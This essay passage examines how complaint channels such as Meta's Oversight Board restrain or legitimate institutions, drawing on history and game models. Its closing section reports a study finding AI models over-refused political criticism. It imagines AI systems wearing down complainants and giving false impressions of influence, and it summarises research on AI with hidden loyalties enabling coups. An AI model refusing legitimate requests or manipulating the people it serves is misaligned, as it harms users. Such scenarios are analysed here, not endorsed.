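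The Board therefore provides very few individual remedies, but it does better at changing rules. The ministry did the opposite when it paid 600 people their heating allowance and left the faulty rule alone. In one of the Board's cases, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software then removed it whenever anyone posted it. After the Board intervened, Meta introduced a system to detect when an entry in the bank is causing many wrongful removals.

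Douek found that the Board learned to work this way. Its early decisions depended on how a single post was translated or what its author intended, but in later ones the Board used individual errors to look for faults in Meta's systems. This weakens premise 2, because a complaint about one post can lead to a change that helps people who never complained.

### What counts as implemented

The Board's five-year report says that Meta has implemented 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations. A few months earlier, the Board's annual report gave a similar figure, 74 percent, but for recommendations that Meta had implemented, was working on or said it already followed. The annual report also included the breakdown.

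| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta did part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done it or already did, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its reply or changed its meaning | 26 |

The first four rows add up to 77 percent of the total, slightly more than the Board reported. But there was published proof of full implementation for only 19 percent, and of full or partial implementation for about a third. The five-year report almost certainly uses the same broad count.

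Meta also judges its own compliance generously. For example, after Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, the Board wanted researchers who had used it to get access to its replacement within three weeks. The Board said it would consider this done once Meta supplied a list of the former users and showed how long each had waited. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta cited privacy in refusing to share the list, described other improvements to the application process, and marked the recommendation "complete".

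### Changes that reached users

The best-known change concerns the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied it to anyone on the company's list of dangerous people, because it assumed the word was praise. The word led to more removals than any other. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to allow it unless the post praised such a person or contained signals of violence. Meta adopted most of the advice and ended the blanket ban.

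The Board's data team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025 and found that the daily number of posts containing the word rose by 19.5 percent among posts with more than 50,000 views. However, Israel's war with Hezbollah escalated in September 2024, so people would probably have written more about martyrs even without the policy change. The Board also did not force the change on Meta, which had asked for advice after its own staff failed to agree on a new policy. The Board probably helped one side win an internal argument.

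A rule about government requests is better evidence of restraint. In a case about a post on the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, the Board found that Meta had misplaced for three years an internal exception that might have protected such posts. The Board also recommended that Meta tell users when a government had requested a removal. Meta now does this, and names the government body unless the law forbids it. Activists had raised concerns about government requests for years without success.

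They had also complained since 2016 about how Meta treated Palestinian users. On the Board's recommendation, Meta commissioned an outside review, which reported in 2022 that the company's moderation appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. In both cases Meta exposed itself to criticism it had previously avoided, which is hard to explain without the Board.

Other gains came slowly. In January 2021, the Board began asking Meta to tell users which rule they had supposedly broken. Meta has done so since 2024.

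### Independence and the hardest questions

Douek, who reviewed the Board's decisions up to June 2023, concluded that Meta had not captured it. Many people had expected the Board to be a sham, and critics had called it toothless, with some urging its members to resign. When Meta argued that a case was over because it had already restored the post, the Board rejected the argument and kept the case. The charter required members only to pay attention to human rights norms on free expression, but they made human rights law their main authority and once overturned a decision because Meta's rule violated that law. Meta acknowledged that the Board's recommendations went further than it had expected and that several would take years of investment.

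Douek mainly criticizes how the Board uses this independence. She argues that it has too often avoided giving a definite answer in the hardest cases, which it was supposed to settle. In 2021, for example, it upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but objected that the suspension had no end date. It told Meta to choose a proper penalty within six months, which returned the most contentious part of the decision to the company.

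She also finds the Board's reasoning thin. It cites human rights law in every decision but has not explained how principles meant to limit governments should apply to a company that runs a private platform. Its rulings are therefore hard to predict and do little to explain to the public why Meta's rules are justified.

Another weakness is how the Board measures its impact. Douek objects that it tracks whether Meta adopts a change, not whether users are better off. The five-year report has more data about users, but some of it has the same problem. At the Board's suggestion, Meta let people explain the context of a post when they appeal. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals for hateful conduct, and 80 percent of those appealing added an explanation. This suggests that people want a hearing, as research on the voice effect would predict, but it doesn't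 show that Meta made better decisions. When Meta had previously let users add information to their appeals, it found only 2 percent of that information useful.

Meta also refused or abandoned some of the most sensitive requests. It would not seriously investigate its part in spreading the election fraud story that preceded the Capitol attack, or publish a separate report on its moderation during the Covid-19 pandemic. It asked the Board for advice about the war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request against the Board's wishes.

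The Board gained acceptance despite all this. Journalists cover its rulings much as they cover a court's. Rights groups and American legislators send it comments, and Israel's Supreme Court has cited it as an example of the due process that Meta gives users. Douek attributes this acceptance partly to the fact that almost anything looks better than Zuckerberg deciding alone and in secret. People also disagree about what oversight of social media should achieve, which leaves the Board free to define success in ways that suit it. She compares Meta to authoritarian governments that let judges be fairly independent but keep important matters away from them.

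Her account is good evidence that premise 3 holds, but mostly for journalists, scholars, judges and officials. It offers little evidence about ordinary users, and the experiments by Vaccaro and Pan and their colleagues suggest that such procedures do not easily win them over. The Board's standing can also hurt Meta. American lawmakers have cited the company's refusal to follow "its own" Board as proof of its failures, an argument that works only because people take the Board seriously.

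### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organizations rated the accuracy of posts. It would replace the programme with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to each other's posts. Meta also loosened its hate speech rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Gizmodo's *Meta's Oversight Board Is Worried Meta's New Policies Will Harm Human Rights* quotes Zuckerberg's explanation that there had been "too many mistakes and too much censorship".

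Meta did not ask the Board for an opinion before making these core decisions about what billions of people may say and read. The Board at first welcomed parts of the announcement, a response that Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* called an "ill-considered quasi-endorsement". In April it was much more critical. According to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, the Board objected that Meta had acted "hastily" and had not said whether it had first examined the risks to human rights.

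The Board can give a policy advisory opinion only if Meta asks for one, so it responded through decisions on individual posts and attached 17 recommendations to them. One case concerned two videos about transgender people's use of women's bathrooms and participation in women's sports. Meta had left them up because it found no explicit call for exclusion, according to Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos*. The Board agreed they could stay. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* records that a minority of members wanted them removed, and that the Board objected to the word "transgenderism" in Meta's new rules because rules should be neutral.

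In its formal reply, Meta committed to none of the four recommendations in that case. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that the company would "consider ways to update the terminology" but said that clear rules sometimes need language that offends people. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, last updated in June 2026, still listed the terminology recommendation as "Assessing Feasibility" almost a year after the reply. Requests to study how the new rules affect LGBTQIA+ people and people in poorer regions had the same status. So did a request to compare the speed, accuracy and volume of Community Notes with those of fact-checking, according to Meta's report on the second half of 2025. Replies like these may even raise the Board's implementation rate, depending on how the Board classifies them.

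This strongly supports premise 4. Meta reversed major policies without consulting the Board, which it had created to handle difficult questions about speech, and there is no sign that the Board's objections changed any of them. The test is imperfect because the Board had often accused Meta of removing too much, and its majority allowed the two videos. But the Board clearly wanted Meta to assess the risks and could not get it to do even that.

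### Community Notes, account bans and deepfakes

Meta did consult the Board about expanding Community Notes outside the United States, and in November 2025 the Board agreed to advise. It recommended that Meta give the most weight to factors that could make the notes themselves harmful, and keep the notes out of countries with such risks until the company had shown that it could reduce those risks. In June 2026 Meta said it would follow this guidance in part. The advice may protect people in dangerous places, but it concerned how to expand Community Notes, not whether Meta should have replaced fact-checking with them.

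Douek saw few signs in 2024 that Meta would widen the Board's jurisdiction, but it has since grown in one respect. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, announced that the Board would review Meta's decisions to disable accounts for the first time. Losing an account can harm someone far more than losing a post, as the activists and sex educators in Are's study knew. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that in June the Board found "serious questions" about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts.

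Meta accepted the Board's practical proposals on deepfakes, realistic fake videos and images made with AI, more readily than a new set of rules. In May 2026 it agreed to carry out parts of recommendations on better detection tools, watermarks and visible information about where content came from, but refused to write a separate standard for AI-generated content. In September the Board issued two more decisions criticizing Meta's protection against deepfakes, particularly those used to harass refugees and women, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026). In one of them, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board told Meta to take down a fake video of a British local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees.

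Meta's handling of elections showed how far a written policy can be from practice. In 2023 the Board asked Meta for a way to measure how well it protects elections, and in June 2025 Meta said it had created a framework. The Board listed this among its accomplishments, although it admitted it had not yet seen the framework in use. Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, Meta removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump. It also restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. According to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026), Meta blamed technical faults for the removals.

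The Oversight Board (2026) replied that Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings error and that expert reviewers should have handled Lula's accounts. It added that Meta had still not published figures showing how well its election enforcement works. The Board's co-chairs made these criticisms in a press statement, and Meta has promised to reply publicly only to formal recommendations.

### Who needs whom

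Support for the Board has shown signs of shrinking. It made what it called targeted budget cuts in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had 21 members instead of the 40 Meta originally planned. No other social media company has joined it or set up a similar body. But in May 2026 Meta agreed to fund it through 2028, a year longer than before. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta also promised to keep referring difficult cases and answering questions about them. He offers to share the Board's lessons with AI developers.

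Meta has already paid into the trust that funds the Board, which protects the Board from being punished for any single ruling, but the trust does not oblige Meta to pay again. The Board therefore depends on Meta continuing to want it, and the users who appeal have little to withhold from Meta besides their attention. In 2018 Meta badly needed to look accountable to legislators and the press. If that need weakens, the Board will lose much of its leverage, even if its members remain as independent as they are now.

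## When a complaint channel restrains the institution that runs it

Meta benefits from looking accountable, so other people can put pressure on it by threatening that appearance. The best reply to critics of complaint channels starts from this vulnerability. An institution that relies on a channel to make its power look legitimate has to let the channel rule against it sometimes, or nobody will be persuaded.

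### E. P. Thompson and the Black Act

The English historian E. P. Thompson made this argument about law in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975). The book is about the Black Act of 1723, which extended the death penalty to offences such as stealing deer and cutting down trees. The act was named after the blackened faces of the offenders, many of whom were defending old rights to use land that the wealthy had taken over. Thompson was a Marxist, and most of the book reads as evidence that law is a tool of the ruling class.

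Thompson then added an afterword that dismayed many of his colleagues on the left. *An Unqualified Human Good* (Cole, 2001) quotes a letter from his widow, the historian Dorothy Thompson, recalling a "very heated discussion" in which she told him he was too ready to dismiss law as an instrument of power. In the afterword, Thompson wrote that evidently unjust law will "mask nothing, legitimize nothing". To persuade people, courts had to follow their own rules, which sometimes meant ruling for a poor man against a rich one. Small tenants occasionally won cases by citing sixteenth-century precedents.

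*The rhetoric and the rules of a society*, on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, quotes Thompson's phrase that the rulers became "prisoners of their own rhetoric". They had used the law to justify their power, so they could not openly break it without losing that justification. When radical printers were attacking the government around the end of the eighteenth century, its leaders could have abandoned legality and ruled by force, but Thompson argued that they submitted to the law instead.

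Cole also sets out objections to Thompson's argument. Adrian Merritt agreed that law sometimes favors the poor, but thought these small victories pacify people while the system goes on serving capital. The legal historian Morton Horwitz argued that equal procedures help those with the money and skill to exploit them, and that they teach people to judge how a decision was made and ignore what it does. Cole replies that these critics read too much into Thompson, who claimed only that rulers bound by rules are better than rulers with unlimited power. Even Merritt conceded that the rule of law has some value compared with arbitrary power.

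Both sides accept that a complaint channel that legitimates an institution also restrains it somewhat, but they disagree about how much. For example, a bank that wants its complaint office to stay credible may pay 80 families for their crops but still build the dam.

Thompson's argument is also weaker for complaint channels than for courts. The English gentry needed the law to protect their estates from the Crown, and they could not keep that protection to themselves. The World Bank does not depend on the Inspection Panel to protect its own property, so it can weaken the Panel and risk nothing worse than criticism.

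### A simple model of when an institution gives way

A small model can show how far legitimacy alone would restrain an institution. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a complaint office has published a finding against the bank, which can obey it or ignore it. Four things matter:

- V is the value to the bank of keeping its decision.
- G is the legitimacy the bank would lose by ignoring the finding.
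- L is what outsiders, such as a parliament that helps fund the bank, could withhold.
- q is the chance that they would actually withhold it.

The bank gives way when V is less than G + qL. V, G and qL must be in the same units, as if the bank could put a price on its reputation.

| Decision | V | G | q | L | G + qL | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay for crops, no outside pressure | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Gives way |
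| Build the dam, parliament unlikely to act | 50 | 15 | 0.2 | 100 | 35 | Keeps its decision |
| Build the dam, parliament more likely to act | 50 | 15 | 0.4 | 100 | 55 | Gives way |
| Build the dam, parliament has less to withhold | 50 | 15 | 0.4 | 25 | 25 | Keeps its decision |

The payment for crops fits Thompson's argument, because legitimacy alone is enough to win it. Legitimacy is not enough to stop the dam, as Merritt would expect. That also requires qL, the probability that the parliament acts times the amount it can withhold, to exceed 35. If the parliament can withhold 100, it needs to be only a little more than 35 percent likely to act. If it can withhold just 25, the dam goes ahead even if the parliament is certain to act, since 15 + 25 is 40 and stopping the dam takes more than 50.

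A complaint office cannot do much about L, but it can raise q. A parliament that distrusts campaigners may believe an investigator who has read the loan file. If campaigning alone makes q 0.2 and the finding doubles it, neither the campaign nor the finding would have stopped the dam alone. Roughly the same thing seems to have happened with the World Bank Group's palm oil lending. The office can also raise G by publishing what it finds, because the bank loses no public standing by ignoring a secret report.

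These quantities also change over time. If the bank obeys its complaint office for years, people may expect it to continue, and then open defiance would hurt the bank more. With G at 40 instead of 15, the bank would give up the dam even with q at 0.2, because the total would be 60. But a good record could also lower G, if the public forgives one refusal by a bank that usually complies. V can also rise when a concession would set a precedent, as the UN seems to have feared with the poisoned families in Kosovo.

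The model leaves out officials who obey because they believe in the rules. Thompson thought there were always some among lawyers, who spent years studying the law. Such officials might give up a valuable decision even when nobody outside the institution could punish them for keeping it.

It also treats the institution as a single person, although leaders need staff to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn (2021) study administrators who must decide whether to take part in a policy that violates people's rights, where each one's choice depends on what the others are likely to do. If everyone knows what the law forbids, and knows that everyone else knows it, administrators can better predict one another's choices. On this account, publicizing human rights law can make a government more likely to comply. A published finding might work the same way inside a bank, by showing an engineer who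 has doubts that colleagues have good reason to object too.

Finally, nobody can observe V, G, q or L directly. Someone could easily explain any outcome afterwards by claiming that V must have been high, so anyone using the model needs evidence of what the institution wanted before the complaint was decided.

### Redress before taxes

The English have long attached complaints to something the ruler needed. Medieval kings needed Parliament's consent for most direct taxes, and subjects used Parliament to petition the king about grievances. In 1401 the House of Commons asked Henry IV to answer its petitions before it granted him a tax. He refused, saying this was not the custom. Later Parliaments often delayed the grant until late in the session, by which time the king had usually answered the petitions.

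The clearest test came in 1628, when Charles I was at war with Spain and France and had forced wealthy subjects to lend him money, jailing some who refused. The Commons agreed to new taxes but held back the tax bill until he accepted the Petition of Right, which declared that he could not tax people without Parliament's consent or imprison them without giving a reason. The petition limited core decisions of a king who needed money and thought he was entitled to it.

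Charles then made peace and ruled without Parliament for eleven years. He raised money in other ways, including a levy called ship money that Parliament had never approved. In the model's terms, L had fallen, so he resumed what he had promised to stop. In 1640 he needed an army to fight the Scots and had to call Parliament again. The next year Parliament made ship money illegal.

His opponents made uneven progress after that, and civil war broke out in 1642. The more lasting change followed the revolution of 1688, when William III and Mary II replaced James II. William was fighting an expensive war with France, and Parliament gave him too little permanent income to govern without it. Parliament has met every year since 1689. A king who needs a new grant every year has to keep listening after an emergency has passed, when he could otherwise break the word he gave in accepting a petition.

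This history is less encouraging for people like the families in the valley. The men in the Commons were mostly landowners, lawyers and merchants, and they or the people who elected them paid the taxes. A laborer with a grievance against the king had nothing comparable to withhold and needed a member of Parliament to take up the complaint.

### Why a ruler might accept binding limits

A king who accepts a limit only because he needs money will try to escape it later. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the American economist Roger Myerson uses a model to explain why some rulers still create bodies that could bring them down.

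A leader wants to rule an island that produces a steady income. To win it and defeat later challengers, he needs captains to fight for him, and he promises to pay them afterwards. Once he has won, he will be tempted to keep the money. If the captains never talk to each other, he can cheat them one at a time without the rest finding out. They know this beforehand, so few will join him.

Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet regularly and learn how the leader has treated each of them. If he cheats one, they all stop trusting him. He then keeps the island's whole income until the next challenger arrives, but loses that battle because nobody fights for him.

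A numerical example using Myerson's formulas shows when this threat works. Suppose the island yields 90 a year, a challenger comes about once every five years, and the leader discounts future income at 5 percent a year. Each battle costs a captain 5, and rivals always have as many captains as the leader, so the leader's chance of winning is one half. Fighting is then worthwhile for a captain only if he is offered at least 2.5 a year.

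| | 10 captains | 20 captains |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay each year | 25 | 50 |
| What the leader keeps each year | 65 | 40 |
| Long-run value of paying them | 433 | 267 |
| Long-run value of cheating them | 360 | 360 |

With 10 captains, the leader does better by keeping his promise, so they can believe him, but with 20 he does better by cheating, and they will know it. The court lets him recruit up to 14 captains. Because it makes him stronger as well as restraining him, he has a reason to create it himself.

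This supports Thompson, because it shows how an institution could gain from a body that can punish it. But Myerson stresses that the leader's agreement is with his active supporters, not the general population. The farmers on the island do not belong to the court, and the captains may be happy for the leader to tax the farmers heavily. This would help explain why states accept binding arbitration of claims by foreign investors, whose money they want, but rarely offer anything similar to other foreigners they have harmed.

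The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) explains in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* how limits might protect a wider group. He treats the defense of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. A ruler who needs the support of only one of two groups can rob the other and share the proceeds with the group that supports him. If both groups would resist an attack on either one, the ruler no longer gains by trying. This requires them to agree on what counts as an attack, and each to expect the other to act.

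Weingast applies this to the revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had moved against the Whigs with support from the Tories. When James II alienated the Tories as well, the two parties combined against him, and in 1689 the Declaration of Rights gave them a shared list of things a monarch must not do. Lenders also benefited. According to the Niskanen Center's *The paradox of power*, the English government could borrow far more, and more cheaply, once lenders were confident it would repay them. This helped it win wars against France.

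A complaint body could play a similar role by giving separate groups the same account of what an institution did wrong. But Weingast's solution works only if each group is willing to defend the other. A bank's funders have to care enough about the people in the valley to act on a finding, and the funders may themselves benefit from the dam.

### How to tell restraint from legitimation

Complaint channels often publish their success rates, but these are weak evidence of restraint, because most successful complaints may concern decisions the institution was happy to reverse. Meeting the effectiveness criteria for grievance mechanisms in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights is also weak evidence, since a channel could be accessible, predictable and transparent without ever making the institution give up anything important. Five other signs, drawn from the argument so far, may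 be more informative.

The most direct evidence that a complaint channel restrains an institution is that, after a complaint, the institution gave up a decision it clearly valued. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers must first show that it valued the decision, for instance from money already committed or managers' efforts to defeat the complaint. The suspension of palm oil lending passes this test because the IFC had wanted to stay in the business. A lack of such losses is weaker evidence that the channel fails to restrain the institution, because fear of complaints may already have deterred the riskiest plans.

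**Power to open inquiries.** An institution that controls which questions a complaint body can consider can avoid unwelcome findings without having to ignore them. The CAO was able to investigate Bridge International Academies without waiting for a complaint. By contrast, Meta's Oversight Board could not give a general opinion on the end of fact-checking because Meta never asked for one.

Outsiders can hardly act on a finding they never see, so a complaint channel needs to be able to publish findings against the institution's wishes. The Oversight Board did this when it publicly criticized Meta's policy changes in 2025. The Kosovo panel is an even clearer example, but it won no compensation for anyone. Published findings can restrain an institution only if someone with leverage reads and uses them.

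**Funding the institution cannot cut.** The Oversight Board has only part of this protection, because its trust protects past payments but not future ones. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had significantly reduced the Board's funding that year, signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Its sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions, and described talks about a possible split, after which the trust would set up a new body to serve other platforms. The following month, Meta agreed to add $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, compared with $30 million in 2024. There is no evidence that Meta was punishing the Board for a particular ruling, and it was cutting costs elsewhere to pay for AI. But whatever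 Meta's motive, members who know that the money may run out in two years have a reason to be careful.

Whether a channel keeps its powers after it has acted against the institution's interests is more informative than how long it has existed, because an institution has no reason to close a channel that never troubles it. The Security Council's Ombudsperson kept its powers after removing dozens of names from the sanctions list. When the CAO's finding on Cambodia threatened the IFC's microfinance business, the board rejected the finding and told the CAO to take no more cases of that kind. The Oversight Board has yet to face this test, since it has never made Meta give up anything on that scale.

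A channel could pass the middle three tests and still restrain nobody. For example, a well-funded body might publish fierce reports for years that everyone ignores. Those three tests measure whether a channel can restrain an institution, but only the first and last show what happens when the institution has a lot to lose.

### Whether to boycott the Oversight Board

People who conclude that a complaint channel mainly legitimates the institution that runs it may stop taking part. Campaigners have at least twice asked the members of Meta's Oversight Board to do this.

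In July 2020, before Facebook's Oversight Board had heard a case, a group of American organizations, including the Sierra Club and Free Press, wrote to five of its members in the United States. They asked the members to demand real authority or publicly step down, the first request of this kind. Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020) contains the full letter, which argued that a "toothless" board lent Facebook "a false air of legitimacy". Facebook had repeatedly postponed the Board's launch and now planned to open it in late autumn. An audit Facebook published that month had also found that the Board's narrow remit made it impossible to review election content properly.

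The second came after Meta's changes of January 2025. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which has more than 250 member groups and individuals, asked the whole Board to resign. In a letter quoted in Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, the coalition argued that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight" and that a mass resignation would show solidarity with the people harmed, increase public pressure, and stop Meta from hiding behind a body with no real power.

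The co-chairs replied that the Board was investigating how the changes affected its current cases and would continue to issue binding decisions, along with recommendations that Meta had to answer. Two members, the journalists Alan Rusbridger and Khaled Mansour, had already argued for staying on the Board in *Mark Zuckerberg is playing narrow politics with Trump*, published in Prospect in the week of Meta's announcement. Writing for themselves, they called the changes hasty and political. They said they had joined because one man should not control the speech of billions of people, and few would want politicians to control it either. They thought Meta's eagerness to please Trump made an independent body more necessary.

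The Board's record gives some support to both sides. According to Douek, many early critics argued that engaging with the Board at all would legitimate a corrupt institution, but the Board went on to win real reforms. If the members had resigned in 2020, users might still not know when a government had asked Meta to remove their posts. But staying can also change the members. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the Board's decisions after January 2025 set a high bar for calling something hateful, perhaps under the influence of Meta's new policy. The Board also seemed increasingly protective of expression when it applied international law, even though Meta's policy should not affect that analysis. Members may simply have believed this was right, since the Board had often defended free speech before.

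The rollout of Community Notes shows what the Board can still achieve. In March 2026 the Board warned that the notes "are not a proper substitute" for fact-checking. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) reports that in the first six months, US users produced only about 900 published notes, while fact-checkers' work led to labels on roughly 35 million posts in the EU. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one fact-check can label thousands of copies of the same claim, but the gap is still very large.

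Meta later announced that it would test the notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed Meta's decision to follow its advice and test them before expanding further. But it said some of these countries had the risks it had warned about, such as political violence and large disinformation networks. Meta had not yet sent a report the Board had requested on how it would decide whether to go beyond testing. Meta's announcement also mentioned phasing out fact-checking, and the Board urged Meta not to use the notes to justify doing so.

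Whether resignation would have achieved more depends on who Meta wanted to impress. Rusbridger and Mansour thought Zuckerberg's video announcing the changes seemed meant for Trump alone. Trump would hardly have objected if the Board had disappeared, so resignations would have done Meta little harm with him. They might have done more harm in Europe, where regulators were asking large platforms to show that they manage the risks of harmful speech. But the members could have resigned only once, and they would have lost their access to Meta's internal information.

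For that reason, a threat to resign often achieves more than a resignation. The 2020 letter called for such a threat, since the members could have stayed if Facebook had given them more authority, while the 2025 letter called on them to leave without setting any terms. The Kosovo panel made its harshest criticism in its final report, when it had no cooperation left to withdraw. A threat a few years earlier, while the UN mission still needed a body it could point to, might have won something for the families.

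### Boycott, complaint and protest together

Complainants face a harder choice than board members, because they may need the money. If the 80 families in the valley refuse to use the bank's complaint office, they lose their best chance of being paid for their crops, while the bank loses a few entries in its complaint statistics and may report that fewer people are unhappy. Each family also has a reason to break the boycott quietly while the others hold out.

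A boycott makes more sense when people would have to give up something valuable to take part. At Porgera, the eleven women who refused Barrick's packages had lawyers ready to sue, and they settled for far more than the others had received. A boycott also makes sense when the institution needs people to participate. An authority might need them if it could not get a loan approved without holding a consultation. By staying away, the families would then be withholding something the bank wants, and they could say publicly what would bring them back.

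In most other cases, the evidence favors complaining while keeping up pressure outside the channel. Chinese county governments were more likely to answer a request for help when the person asking hinted at collective action. The fishing communities at Mundra used a CAO finding in the lawsuit that narrowed the immunity of international organizations, although they received no money themselves. In the model, the complaint raises q, while protest and litigation can increase what the institution stands to lose. Kadi's removal from the sanctions list also followed years of litigation outside the UN.

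To combine them, the families would need to check the rules on confidentiality and pending lawsuits before filing, and they should have their own lawyer read any settlement. If the bank's investigation will take two years and the reservoir will fill in one, they need to seek a court order or organize their protest before the finding arrives.

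## Complaint channels under an AI hegemon

An AI hegemon is a state, alliance or company whose lead in AI lets it make decisions for people abroad who can neither vote on those decisions nor refuse them. A community that complains while also protesting or suing relies on someone having something the institution needs, but an AI hegemon might need much less from other people.

Suppose an alliance of rich countries owns the only AI systems that can run a nation's power grid, dams and air defenses well. The government that rules the valley rents these systems because its neighbors do and it would fall behind without them. The systems then plan a new reservoir over the fields of the 200 families. To reject the plan, the government would have to give up the systems that run its power grid.

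A company could also hold this kind of power. The East India Company governed much of India with its own army until the British state took over in 1858.

### How close anyone is to this position

AI companies already make some decisions for people abroad, perhaps without meaning to. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested how AI models handle requests for material that criticizes governments. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about governments that restrict speech, but only 14 percent of requests about governments that permit it. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026), the models often cited the laws of the country being criticized, even though the researchers sent their requests from Australia. Someone in Australia who asks for a leaflet against a foreign dictator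 could therefore be refused because of that dictator's censorship laws.

But she could try another of the ten models in the test, which came from several competing companies, or write the leaflet herself. Her government could also regulate the models or ban them. No AI company is so far ahead that people are unable to refuse it.

The United States comes closer in that, since 2022, it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, whose people have no vote in American elections. But it depends on factories in Taiwan for most of these chips, and those factories use machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A lead in AI also has to last, and competitors may copy a system before its owner can use it to gain power over anyone.

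### An answer for every complainant

Today's complaint channels can't give everyone much attention. The Oversight Board, for example, decides only a tiny share of the appeals it receives. AI could answer every appeal within a minute, politely and in the complainant's own language.

This would leave critics of individualization with much less to object to. In the heating allowance example, complaints corrected only 3 percent of the harm, mostly because so few people complained. If AI made complaining so easy that 80 percent did, and the ministry paid all of them, complaints would correct 80 percent of the harm even though the faulty rule stayed in place.

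But it works only for harms that an institution can undo one person at a time. The families in the valley cannot each choose a different height for the dam. The alliance's AI could negotiate a generous payment with every family separately without anyone considering whether the reservoir should exist.

Paying everyone is also expensive, so an institution could use AI to predict who would organize a campaign, and pay only them. Suppose that 100 of the 20,000 people wrongly denied the allowance would start a campaign. A model trained on old complaints correctly flags 80 of them, but it also flags 5 percent of the other 19,900, or 995 people. Only about one in 13 of the people flagged would be an organizer, which would be very inaccurate for a police force that wanted to arrest the organizers. The ministry can tolerate these errors because it still pays 80 of the 100 organizers, and it pays 1,075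 people in total instead of 20,000, about 5 percent of the full cost.

The plan could fail if people compare what they were offered. The women at Porgera who had accepted Barrick's packages protested once they heard what others had received. Some organizers would also keep campaigning after the ministry paid them, because they were angry about the rule itself.

AI could also take up people's time. A human handler who asks for another document has to write the letter and read the reply. An AI system can ask for ten more with almost no effort, while each one may take the complainant an afternoon. Everyone who used the form on Reddit got the same questions, and most gave up. An AI system could learn which questions make which people give up.

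AI might also remove one of the reasons rulers welcome complaints. Leaders in Beijing use petitions to find out what county officials are doing, but they could learn this without petitioners by having AI read the officials' accounts and messages. A hegemon that governs through AI would still have blind spots. The planners in Bangladesh missed islands that appeared only in the dry season, and an AI planner could make a similar mistake that only the farmers would notice.

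### Feeling heard by a machine

Vaccaro and colleagues found that appeals on social media did not make decisions seem fairer. A system that replied to each person's story might do better. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. This fits the theory that people value a hearing as a sign of their standing, since a reply that takes an institution no effort is weak evidence that it values them.

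A hegemon would therefore have a reason to hide which replies came from AI, unless people got used to AI replies. The participants were not complaining to an authority that had harmed them, so the effect could be much smaller for someone losing a field.

AI can change people's minds, too. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model relied mostly on accurate facts. The alliance's AI could use the same skill to explain honestly why the reservoir has to be in the valley, or to give the families a false impression that they had influenced the plan. MacCoun's test, which compares people's perceived influence with their real influence, would distinguish the honest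 explanation from the false impression.

As with the bank, a distant public would probably be easier to reassure than the families. The alliance's citizens might read that all 200 families had a long conversation in their own language and that most rated it highly.

### Whether rulers would still need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and a company needs workers and customers. Even people without a vote can slow down or quit. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition will push states and companies to use it, and they will depend less on people without anyone having planned it. People might keep formal rights that achieve less and less.

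In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. Some governments with large oil revenues neglect their people because they don't need a productive population to tax. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies with large incomes from AI to have a similar reason to stop investing in people.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster way to escape dependence on other people. Seizing power normally requires many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems could replace them. The paper highlights the dangers of systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that someone has trained into a system, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use.

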